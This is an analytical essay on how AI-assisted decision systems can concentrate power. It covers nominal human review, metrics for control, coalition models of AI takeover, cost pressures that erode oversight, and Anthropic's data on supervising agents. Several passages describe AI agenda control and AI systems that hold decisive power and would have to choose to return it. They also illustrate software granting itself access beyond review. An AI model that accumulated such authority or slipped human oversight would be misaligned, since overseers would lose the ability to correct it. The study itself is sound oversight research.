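# Concentration of power in AI-assisted decision systems: efficiency pressure, path dependence and the case for externally reviewable limits

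## What it means for decision-making power to be concentrated

An AI-assisted decision system consists of people, software and procedures that together reach decisions, with AI proposing, filtering or executing some of them. Banks use these systems to approve loans, employers use them to sift job applications, and online platforms use them to filter speech. Power in such a system is concentrated when the decisions of one person, office, organisation or AI system take effect more widely than anyone else's and nobody else can stop or reverse them. Whoever or whatever holds that position is the dominant actor.

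Organisations hand decisions to AI mainly because it is faster and cheaper than staff. Some researchers argue that this pressure, when reinforced by scale and the difficulty of reversing course, steadily shifts authority toward one dominant actor. They add that shortages of money, machinery and expertise slowed the spread of earlier dangerous technologies but limit AI much less. The argument conflates claims about offices, markets and states, although "power" means something slightly different in each.

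### From advice to execution

A bank that lends to households can use software at four points in the process. The software can advise, by giving each application a score that a loan officer reads before deciding. It can filter, by choosing which applications the officer sees. It can make the final decision to approve or refuse a loan. It can also execute the decision, by issuing the contract and sending the money.

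These roles differ in whether they hold a decision right, which is the recognised authority to settle a matter rather than advise on it or carry it out. Payment software that sends money on an officer's instruction executes thousands of decisions but holds no decision right. Filtering is harder to classify. An applicant whose file never reaches the officer gets no loan, and the officer never learns that there was anything to decide, even though nobody at the bank may think of the filter as a decision-maker.

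Formal titles are a poor guide to who decides in practice. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a philosophical paper on bias in AI, describes a loan officer who can only tell a refused applicant that nothing can be done. The officer's signature still makes the refusal legally valid, but the program determines the outcome and the officer has become a "ritual officiant". Formal human approval that rarely changes an outcome is nominal review.

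Some lenders have also dropped the signature. Upstart (2025), an American lending platform whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 428,056 loans for the third quarter of that year and classed 91% of them as fully automated. For a personal loan, this means that no one at the company had to be involved at any step from the first rate request to the final funding. The percentage covers only completed loans. Upstart also reported that 20.6% of legitimate rate inquiries became loans, which implies about 2.1 million inquiries, of which roughly 1.65 million did not lead to a loan. Some of those applicants chose not to proceed and others were refused, but the automation figure does not show how many of the refusals a person looked at. It also does not cover work by the partner banks' own staff.

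### Three kinds of dominant actor

The debate often conflates three situations. In the first, an AI system dominates an organisation, as when a lending model's outputs take effect and no employee can overturn them. In the second, an organisation's leaders use AI to dominate it. For example, a head of credit who sets the model's cut-off score replaces the judgement of a hundred branch managers. The model has no authority of its own, because the head of credit can change the cut-off at any time. In the third, one company or government dominates a society, as when one supplier's model decides loan applications at most of a country's banks.

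These situations can occur together, but none implies the others. A model may make the lending decisions at a small bank with forty competitors, and a company may dominate its market even though its managers overrule its software every day. Evidence of one kind of dominance is therefore weak evidence of another. The remedies also differ, since competition law can break up a dominant supplier without restoring loan officers' authority to approve loans.

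*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that if a few companies and models come to make decisions that millions of people used to make, power may concentrate in small groups of people or drift away from humans entirely. It considers concentration in AI systems more pernicious, because voters can remove a president whose risk-taking they dislike, while AI systems may face little democratic oversight and their actions may be harder to explain. The contrast is fair for presidents but less convincing for a lender's head of credit, whom borrowers cannot vote out and who need not publish the cut-off for approving loans. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a forum post, uses "disempowerment" both for people imposing their will on others and for humanity as a whole losing its ability to steer. In the first case, those who gain power at others' expense have a reason to defend it, whereas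 in the second there may be no human beneficiary.

Losing control temporarily is different from losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost both effective influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI, or temporary delegation to it, does not qualify. The paper also allows that people may keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

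### Authority, market share and capability

Authority is easily confused with capability and market share. Capability is how well a system could decide if someone let it, and market share is how much of an industry's business goes through one firm. All three are currently at different levels in British finance, where firms have mostly kept the right to decide, whatever their AI can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs,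 Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

The market for the underlying technology looks quite different. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supply the AI in 53% of the systems that firms rate most important. Three providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. A cloud provider with a large market share does not approve loans, but its share becomes something closer to authority when customers cannot check or refuse its changes. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of the surveyed firms claim a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported.

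In the previous survey, from 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The 2024 figures are shares of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so comparing them does not show that autonomy stayed the same.

Political scientists have long distinguished resources from power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for tracking who gains power from AI, draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who treated power as a relation in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl separated A's bases (money, data, computing power) from A's means of using them, the scope of B's behaviour that A can affect, and the degree to which A can shift the odds. Market share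 and capability are bases in this sense, and bases are inert until somebody uses them. Dahl's critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep an option from coming up for discussion, which closely describes what the loan filter does.

### Shu and Wei's measure of control

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, a theoretical preprint with no data, Shu and Wei (2026) put the argument about concentration into mathematical form. They argue that capital costs, physical plant, specialist staff and regulators limited how widely earlier high-risk technologies could be used, whereas anyone can cheaply copy an improved AI model and build it into existing work. Competing organisations therefore give it more and more of their decisions, other processes adapt to it until the change is hard to reverse, and heavy use improves it further. Decisions gather wherever the system handles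 them most efficiently, while human responsibility is reduced to signing off on them. Serious and irreversible harm then becomes more likely, even if each decision carries only a small risk of error. Shu and Wei conclude that safety does not require proof that AI is always right, provided that AI is not given certain kinds of authority, above all over irreversible acts.

Their basic quantity is decision-energy density. For any person, institution or AI subsystem (a "node"),

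decision-energy density = rate × impact × reach

where rate is the number of decisions the node generates in a period, impact is their average magnitude, and reach is the number of downstream processes or cases in which each decision applies. Multiplying by one more factor gives control mass:

control mass = rate × impact × reach × share taking effect without substantive outside reversal

The share ranges from 0, for a purely advisory node, to 1. Shu and Wei call the node with the largest control mass the sovereignty node, which corresponds to the dominant actor.

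Suppose a bank's credit committee decides 20 loans a day, nobody reverses its decisions, and every loan counts as one unit of impact with a reach of one. Its control mass is 20. A model that scores 10,000 applications a day has a decision-energy density of 10,000. If people reconsider every score before it takes effect, the model's control mass is zero. If 1% of its outputs take effect unreviewed, its control mass is 100, five times the committee's. The two are equal when 0.2% of the model's outputs, or 20 a day, take effect unreviewed. At high volume, a small share of unreviewed outputs is enough to give the model more control mass than the committee, and a manager who knows only that staff check 99% of cases could easily miss this.

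The result depends heavily on the unit of impact. If the committee handles business loans that each matter a hundred times as much as a household loan, its control mass rises to 2,000, far above the model's. Shu and Wei offer no procedure for setting such weights, and it is hard to see how anyone would compare a refused mortgage with a frozen account, let alone with a military strike.

The formula multiplies average impact by the share of cases that escape review, which assumes that unreviewed cases have average impact. The loans that banks leave unreviewed are usually small. If the unreviewed 1% have a tenth of the average impact, the model's actual weight is 10 rather than 100, and the committee still has more power than the model. If a bank left its largest loans unreviewed, the formula would understate the model's weight.

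The measure also makes it hard to tell different kinds of dominant actor apart. If the head of credit sets the model's cut-off once a year, that is 1/365 of a decision a day with a reach of 3.65 million applications, and the product is again 10,000. The head of credit and the model therefore have the same decision-energy density, and an analyst needs information from outside the formula, such as who can change the cut-off, to say which of them is in charge.

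Shu and Wei anticipate the complaint that "energy" is only a metaphor. They reply that they do not mean a physical quantity, and that economists use market power and transaction costs in a similar way. The comparison only partly helps them, since economists have argued for decades over how to estimate both. Kim and colleagues consider it futile to measure an actor's total power with a single absolute number, because power is a relation between particular actors. They propose a profile with several dimensions for each pair of actors instead. Control mass is probably most useful for tracking one workflow over time, where the unit of impact can stay fixed.

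Shu and Wei do commit themselves to predictions that someone could check:

- Organisations that make AI easier to deploy without strengthening the limits on it will rely more on workflows that AI triggers. Machines will originate a growing share of decisions, and people will intervene in substance less often.
- The causal distance between an outcome and an identifiable human originator will widen, with approval chains that ratify proposals and no longer reconstruct the reasons for them.
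- Where limits are weak, tasks, operators' trust and the handling of exceptions will gather around a small number of efficient AI nodes.
- The risk of irreversible loss will rise faster than the error rate of single decisions would suggest, once there are more actions and they depend more on one another.

One proposal for software operations is to measure what fraction of deployments, repairs and grants of access AI tools initiate, and how often people override them. In finance, a researcher could look for lending or trading processes that become irreversible before any real review. In military settings, a researcher could examine whether AI recommendations alter the tempo and the range of options until human review no longer determines the outcome.

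The prediction about irreversible loss follows partly from arithmetic. If each action independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to such a loss, the risk is 0.02% for 20 actions and about 9.5% for 10,000. The same would hold for 10,000 human decisions. Evidence could refute only the part of the prediction about dependence between actions. The predictions about intervention and approval are more informative, but the British survey cannot settle them because it records how much autonomy firms say they grant, not how often a reviewer changes a result.

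### The RAND model of coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), who work at the American non-profit research organisation RAND, address the same concern in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They ask whose agreement is enough to settle a matter, whereas Shu and Wei weigh the output of each node.

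*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a coalition as decisive for option x over option y if the whole body ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do. A coalition is decisive without qualification if this holds for every pair of options, and a decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

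Suppose the bank's credit committee has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a loan, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. Now suppose AI systems hold some of the seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

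With two AI seats, the three humans still have a majority, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, and it needs all three of them to agree. The first AI seat has the largest effect, cutting the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four. A count of seats would not show this, because the number of human seats falls by one each time. The coalition count, however, treats members as independent. If the two AI seats run copies of the same model and always vote together, they need only one of the three humans to form a majority.

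Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. AI enfranchisement means giving AI systems a vote, as in the table. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people in deciding roles. If the bank cuts its committee from five to three, two members are enough to settle a loan, even if no AI sits on the committee. Under AI agenda control, AI holds no seat but shapes which options reach the people who do. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three because people do not know about the options that AI has excluded. It is also the hardest to detect with the metrics. If the loan filter is placed before an all-human committee of five, the count for the final vote remains ten out of ten. An analyst will catch the change only by treating the filtering as a separate decision with its own coalitions.

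In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. *Arrovian juntas*, a mathematical paper on decisive sets, explains that the members of such a coalition form an oligarchy. They can impose any choice they agree on, and each of them has a veto. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) defines as someone whose strict preferences always become the group's. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every rule has a dictator if it always yields a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares each pair of options without regard to the rest. Majority voting avoids this result only because its rankings can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

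The end state, a single minimal coalition, therefore need not involve AI or even oppression. If five human members can act only unanimously, their only minimal coalition is all five of them, and many people would regard that rule as a safeguard. The end state would be alarming if the coalition consisted of AI systems or of very few people, so the number of minimal coalitions means little unless we also know who belongs to them.

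The coalition structure also does not fully explain why the end state should be irreversible. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons: AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and costly. Only the first follows from the mathematics, because a coalition that is decisive for everything is also decisive for changes to the rules. Lost skills and high costs are facts about organisations, and could prevent a bank from removing AI long before its decision-making power was close to being concentrated in a single coalition.

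Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions wherever the stakes are high, as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations and governments track the composition of coalitions over years, because each change may not look alarming on its own. Finally, they recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A minimum number of human seats would do little at a bank where software chooses which files people review, so the requirement would have to cover that selection too.

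Their remaining recommendation is to evaluate how AI affects the structure of human decision-making, which they say existing tests of capability, safety and alignment do not assess. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a related test for individuals, which measures how far AI assistants support their users' agency. An assistant could do well on that test and still leave a committee with nothing to decide. By June 2026 the RAND researchers were developing "agency audits" to fill this gap, and Boudreaux named some of the trends to measure: how often people override a recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many.

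## Efficiency pressure and the loss of real human review

Shu and Wei's argument that decisions gather in one place starts with costs. People who check an AI system's work need salaries and take time, so a firm that does without them can undercut a firm that keeps them. This pressure works as long as competing organisations keep looking for the cheapest acceptable way to operate and can take people out of a process one step at a time. It works even if nobody wants AI to have power or believes that it never errs.

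### The cost function

Shu and Wei write an institution's cost as

cost = (w_H × human review effort) + (w_A × volume of AI work) + cost of delay

where w_H and w_A are the unit prices of human review and AI work. Under competition, institutions minimise the total while still meeting whatever standard of service they have to meet. Human review adds to the total twice, because reviewers draw wages and because customers wait while they work. The cheapest arrangement therefore has people checking fewer of the routine cases, and later fewer of the less routine ones.

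Shu and Wei also suggest an order in which this happens. An organisation automates recommendations, then low-risk execution. It then gives the system access to more tools and lets it handle exceptions and retry failed actions without approval. Eventually it automates permissions, so that software issues access rights whenever a task requires them. At a bank, the software that once scored loan applications would by then be paying out small loans, reading customers' account histories, handling applications that fit no rule and granting itself access to the next database it needs. Each step produces a saving that shows up in the accounts. Each also removes only a little human control, so no manager ever has to approve a proposal to put the software in charge.

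This sequence is an illustration, and Shu and Wei name no organisation that has gone through it. The formula also omits the cost of mistakes, so unless the service standard counts them, the cheapest amount of human review is zero, however bad the AI is. Real firms pay for some of their errors, so whether they keep a review depends on how much it catches and who would otherwise bear the loss.

### Who pays for a missed error

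Suppose a review costs a firm $5 in staff time and delay, and catches one serious error in every 1,000 cases. If each error would cost the firm $2,000, the review prevents an average of $2 in losses to the firm per case, so the firm drops it. If each error would also cost borrowers or other outsiders $10,000, the review was preventing $12 of harm per case in total. Over a million cases without review, the firm saves $5 million on reviews and loses $2 million to the 1,000 errors that get through, while outsiders lose $10 million.

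How often the review has to catch something before it pays depends on whose losses count:

| Losses counted | Loss per error | Review pays if it catches at least |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $2,000 | 1 error in 400 cases |
| The firm's and outsiders' | $12,000 | 1 error in 2,400 cases |

A firm whose AI errs more often than once in 400 cases will keep the review without being told to. If the AI errs less often than once in 2,400 cases, dropping the review is best for everyone taken together, and a rule requiring it would waste money. Between those two rates, the firm gains by dropping a review that the public would want it to keep.

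The argument for external limits depends on that gap. Efficiency pressure alone does not justify them, because a firm that bore the whole $12,000 would weigh the review correctly on its own. Anyone who wants to impose a limit has to show that the losses fall on people who cannot make the firm pay for them.

The pressure on review also grows as AI gets faster. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, notes that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a program takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review. Halving the review time saves 10% of the total. If AI cuts the writing to 8 hours, review takes up 20 of the remaining 28 hours, and halving it saves 36%.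 Review therefore becomes the most attractive place to look for the next saving, even though the reviewers are no slower than before.

### How approval becomes nominal

A firm can cut the cost of review without removing the reviewer by allowing less time for each case. At $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5 and a one-minute review costs $1. Suppose each caught error saves the firm $2,000, and the five-minute review catches one error in 1,000 cases while the one-minute review catches one in 5,000. The firm then loses $3 a case on the longer review and 60 cents on the shorter one. If a law or company policy requires a person to approve every case, both reviews comply, so the firm has a financial reason to choose the shorter one. An auditor who later checks the reviewers' work will find that they catch very few errors, and the firm can cite that as grounds for abolishing them.

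Time pressure does harm partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 experiments by Skitka and colleagues on flight tasks, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from their own research that systems that gave people direct answers instead of helping them deliberate were associated with greater reliance over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. A manager who measured only the early months would have seen faster work and no sign of a problem.

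Spatola argues that workplaces reinforce this through time scarcity, productivity targets and pressure to standardise. An official who questions the system loses time, while the benefit of finding an error may go to someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, among its principles for designing oversight, that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career when throughput targets apply. It also recommends training that includes cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Adding explanations to the system's output is a weaker remedy. According to a Stanford analysis that Spatola cites, explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided.

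Shu and Wei add that approval becomes ceremonial when the reviewer cannot see how the system reached its proposal or has no decent alternative to accepting it. A loan officer who rejects a score has to decide on some other basis. If the bank has stopped interviewing applicants and its staff are out of practice at assessing them, the only alternative may be a long delay. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight should be judged mainly by whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it, and not only by the quality of the operator's judgement. Even if the loan officer is alert, an applicant who never learns what the score was based on cannot do this.

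### How often people override algorithms

Experiments do not support the simplest account of how human review is lost, that people just do what the machine recommends. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often members of the American public and a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point followed correct and incorrect advice from an algorithm. The counts imply samples of about 1,590 and 515 respectively.

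| | General public | West Point |
|---|---|---|
| Followed incorrect advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

In both groups, people were far more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. This result counts against any theory that treats deference as automatic. It is less reassuring about review at work, because the experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Reviewers working through a queue of approvals are exposed to such errors.

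Judges also depart from algorithms fairly often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges who received the PSA, a score of a defendant's pretrial risk, followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of the control group. The review also covers a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Research from 2025 also found frequent overrides, and identified a subset of judges who did better than the algorithm.

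The judges would have reached many of the same conclusions without the score, so an agreement rate of 70% does not mean that the score determined 70% of their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, addresses this problem by testing whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Its literature review also describes a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If that holds in workplaces, reviewers may correct small mistakes while letting large ones through.

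Raw override rates, which Shu and Wei propose to track, are therefore hard to interpret. In the worked example, 1,000 cases contain one error. A reviewer who overturns that error and also 1% of the correct decisions will make about ten mistakes for every one prevented, yet the override rate of just over 1% will look like active oversight. A reviewer who overturned only the error would have a rate of 0.1% and seem to be approving cases without checking them. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to know which overrides were right, for example by planting cases with known answers. The West Point comparison also suggests that firms sometimes have an honest reason to remove people. If reviewers in a real lending office rejected anything close to 45% of the good recommendations, customers as well as shareholders would be better off without them.

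### Whether responsibility becomes untraceable

Shu and Wei go on to claim that as AI makes more decisions, it becomes impossible to trace a consequential action back to a human decision-maker. They state this as a bound:

traceability ≤ β / (1 + γ × decision-energy density of the AI systems)

where β and γ are positive constants. As the density grows without limit, traceability falls to zero. If β is 1, γ is 0.001 and the density is 10,000, as for the loan model in the previous section, traceability is at most one eleventh, or 9%. With γ at 0.00001 the ceiling is 91%. Shu and Wei give no way to estimate γ.

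A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the inverse relation between AI activity and traceability that it was supposed to establish. It assumes that the number of causal paths leading to an action grows with AI activity, and then obtains the bound by "setting traceability inversely proportional" to the number of paths. This restates Shu and Wei's hypothesis in mathematical notation, so someone who doubts the hypothesis has no reason to accept the proof.

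The assumption can also fail because the number of paths that lead back to a person need not stay fixed as AI paths multiply. If a bank records which employee approved the model and the cut-off in force for each automated decision, the attributable paths increase along with the automated ones and their share stays the same. Ten thousand refusals a day can all lead back to one named head of credit. A three-person committee that keeps no minutes may be much harder to hold to account, although it decides only a few cases a week.

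The proposition contains a better claim, which is that a person can be responsible for decisions without having exercised any judgement over them. The head of credit who answers for 10,000 refusals has read none of them, and can explain the policy but not the individual case. Record-keeping identifies who is responsible but doesn't show whether that person exercised judgement. Shu and Wei's prediction about approval chains concerns whether approvers exercise judgement, and a researcher could test it by asking them to explain a sample of their own decisions.

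### Supervising agents by exception

The most detailed public data on how people supervise AI at work come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes, runs and changes programs over many steps. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval and can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

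*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic interprets its figures as a shift from the first role to the second, and the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

That reading is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. A user who approves every action can correct the agent at the approval prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. Once the prompts are gone, the user has to interrupt to make the same corrections, so interruptions can rise even if the user pays less attention. The total number of corrections, including actions refused at the prompt, would be a better guide. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and some may be replacing a default setting they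 never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who trusted the tool enough to keep using it. The Decoder was more reserved about the same study and stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, about 91% of turns run without interruption. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

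Two other results from the study point toward less supervision. When other companies used Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This decline may be harmless, because people should intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the evidence of success is not fully independent.

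For software, then, the data are better evidence that supervision has changed form than that it is disappearing. They are much weaker evidence about lending, where mistakes can be harder to detect. A faulty program often fails its tests, but a creditworthy applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the mistake doesn't appear in the bank's loss figures. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Under the cost argument, that effort could also lead firms to review less, because the more a proper check costs, the more a firm saves by skipping it.

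Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product and would benefit from having no such rule, but its later figures show why approving everything is impractical at scale. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and the company screened each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Eleven full-time employees could spend five minutes on each of the roughly 21,000 decisions blocked that month, but giving five minutes to every decision would take more than 500,000 people. At that volume, people can review only the exceptions, so their supervision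 depends on the screening system picking out the right ones. The blocked share is not an error rate, as 杨 points out in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. It does not count harmful actions that the screen let through.

The same disclosure, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To "lead", on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, means that the AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. On this account, people at Anthropic still hold the decision rights, but they are less directly involved in about a quarter of the work.

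Delegating on this scale appears to speed up development considerably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If the central estimate is even roughly right, a laboratory that restored human approval at every step would lose much of its speed relative to its rivals.

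### Pressures that keep people in the process

Firms also have reasons to keep human review, the most direct being that errors can cost them money. In the worked example, if a mistake cost the firm $50,000 instead of $2,000, a $5 review would pay for itself even if it caught only one error in every 10,000 cases. This may be partly why the large banks and funds mentioned earlier do not let AI decide trades, where a single mistake can be expensive and they bear the loss themselves.

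Liability makes the firm bear losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In the example, the firm keeps the review once an error costs it $5,000. It already loses $2,000 per error, so it would have to pay at least $3,000 of the $10,000 that outsiders lose. A legal right to full compensation may not be enough to make it do so. If only one victim in five sues and wins, the firm expects to pay outsiders $2,000 per error, its total cost is $4,000, and it still drops the review. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. It can even encourage nominal review, if a human employee's signature helps the firm defend itself in court.

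Customers can reward careful firms if they can recognise them. A borrower can compare interest rates in minutes but has no way to learn how long each bank's reviewers spend on a case. Business clients with their own auditors are better placed to ask. People who are not customers, such as someone whose identity a fraudster used to take out a loan, cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

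Decision-makers have sometimes returned to their own judgement after an algorithm was introduced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. This shows that deference can fade with time, contrary to the steady build-up that Spatola describes. However, the judges changed their own behaviour without a deliberate decision by the court system to restore human judgement. They could also go back unusually easily, because they had kept the authority to decide and did not have to compete with cheaper courts. A bank that had dismissed its loan reviewers would have to hire and train new ones, and then compete with banks that still operated without them.

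## Local knowledge and the shift of decisions to headquarters

Cost pressure explains why a firm takes people out of a decision, but not who controls the decision afterwards. A bank that stops paying branch managers to assess borrowers could let each branch choose its own software or settle every loan at head office. Head office used to have a good reason to leave loans to branch managers, who knew things about local borrowers that nobody else did. If AI gives head office that knowledge, decision rights may move there even at a firm that keeps many human reviewers.

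### Why decisions stayed local

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the classic case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. Hayek was attacking plans to run a whole economy from one office, but much of the argument also applies to a large company. Hayek conceded that a committee of experts might well hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing which opportunities will soon be gone. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that may matter to the decision. A head office that sees a café's takings fall by a fifth cannot tell from that figure alone whether the business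 is failing or the council dug up the street for three months. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but would struggle to write it down.

People on the spot still have to coordinate their decisions with everyone else's, and Hayek thought that prices let them do so. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. Hayek therefore thought the choice between central and local decisions depended on whether it is easier to get the scattered knowledge to one authority or to get each individual the little extra knowledge he or she needs. AI could make both easier, so economists who agree about the technology can still disagree about where decisions will be made.

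Herbert Simon described a separate obstacle in the 1950s, which he called "bounded rationality". Even if all the knowledge reached headquarters, nobody there could think about all of it. Some estimates put the speed of conscious reasoning as low as 60 bits per second.

### The Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model both obstacles and ask what happens when AI weakens them. The model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as the managers of two cafés and the company that runs the chain. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. Whoever owns a café decides whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership represents decision rights in the model.

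The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally they produce and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three might have joined. The managers can't cooperate with each other unless headquarters takes part. Since each party bears the full cost of its effort but receives only part of the return, everyone tends to invest too little, and the better form of ownership is the one that gives stronger incentives. For a manager,

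incentive to invest = 1/3 × (value of extra effort when all three cooperate) + 1/6 × (its value with headquarters only) + 1/2 × (its value alone)

Two parameters determine the comparison. The coordination multiplier λ (lambda), which is at least 1, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The local autonomy parameter α (alpha), which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of that effort's one-café value that the manager could still realise without headquarters.

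Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $60 when the manager and headquarters run one café together, and α is 0.2, so the same hour is worth $12 to a manager working alone. The first term of the formula is the same whoever owns the cafés. If the manager owns one, the other two terms come to $60/6 + $12/2 = $16. If headquarters owns both, the manager has nothing to run alone and the last term disappears, but the middle term grows to λ × $10. The managers' incentives are therefore stronger under central ownership if λ is above 1.6. Headquarters' own incentives are always at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so above 1.6 centralisation is certain to produce more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition is the general version:

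central ownership yields a higher surplus if λ > 1 + 3α

Below the threshold, central ownership could still be better if headquarters' effort matters enough. With λ at 1.3, for example, it gives managers a weaker incentive ($13 against $16) but headquarters a stronger one.

The second proposition brings in Hayek. Suppose that each manager's local knowledge is inalienable, so that nobody else can own it, and that a café is useless without it. When headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café now gains it nothing, because it can't run that café without the knowledge in the other manager's head. The managers' incentives are $10 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership, while those of headquarters do not change. In symbols,

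surplus under local ownership > surplus under central ownership, for any value of λ

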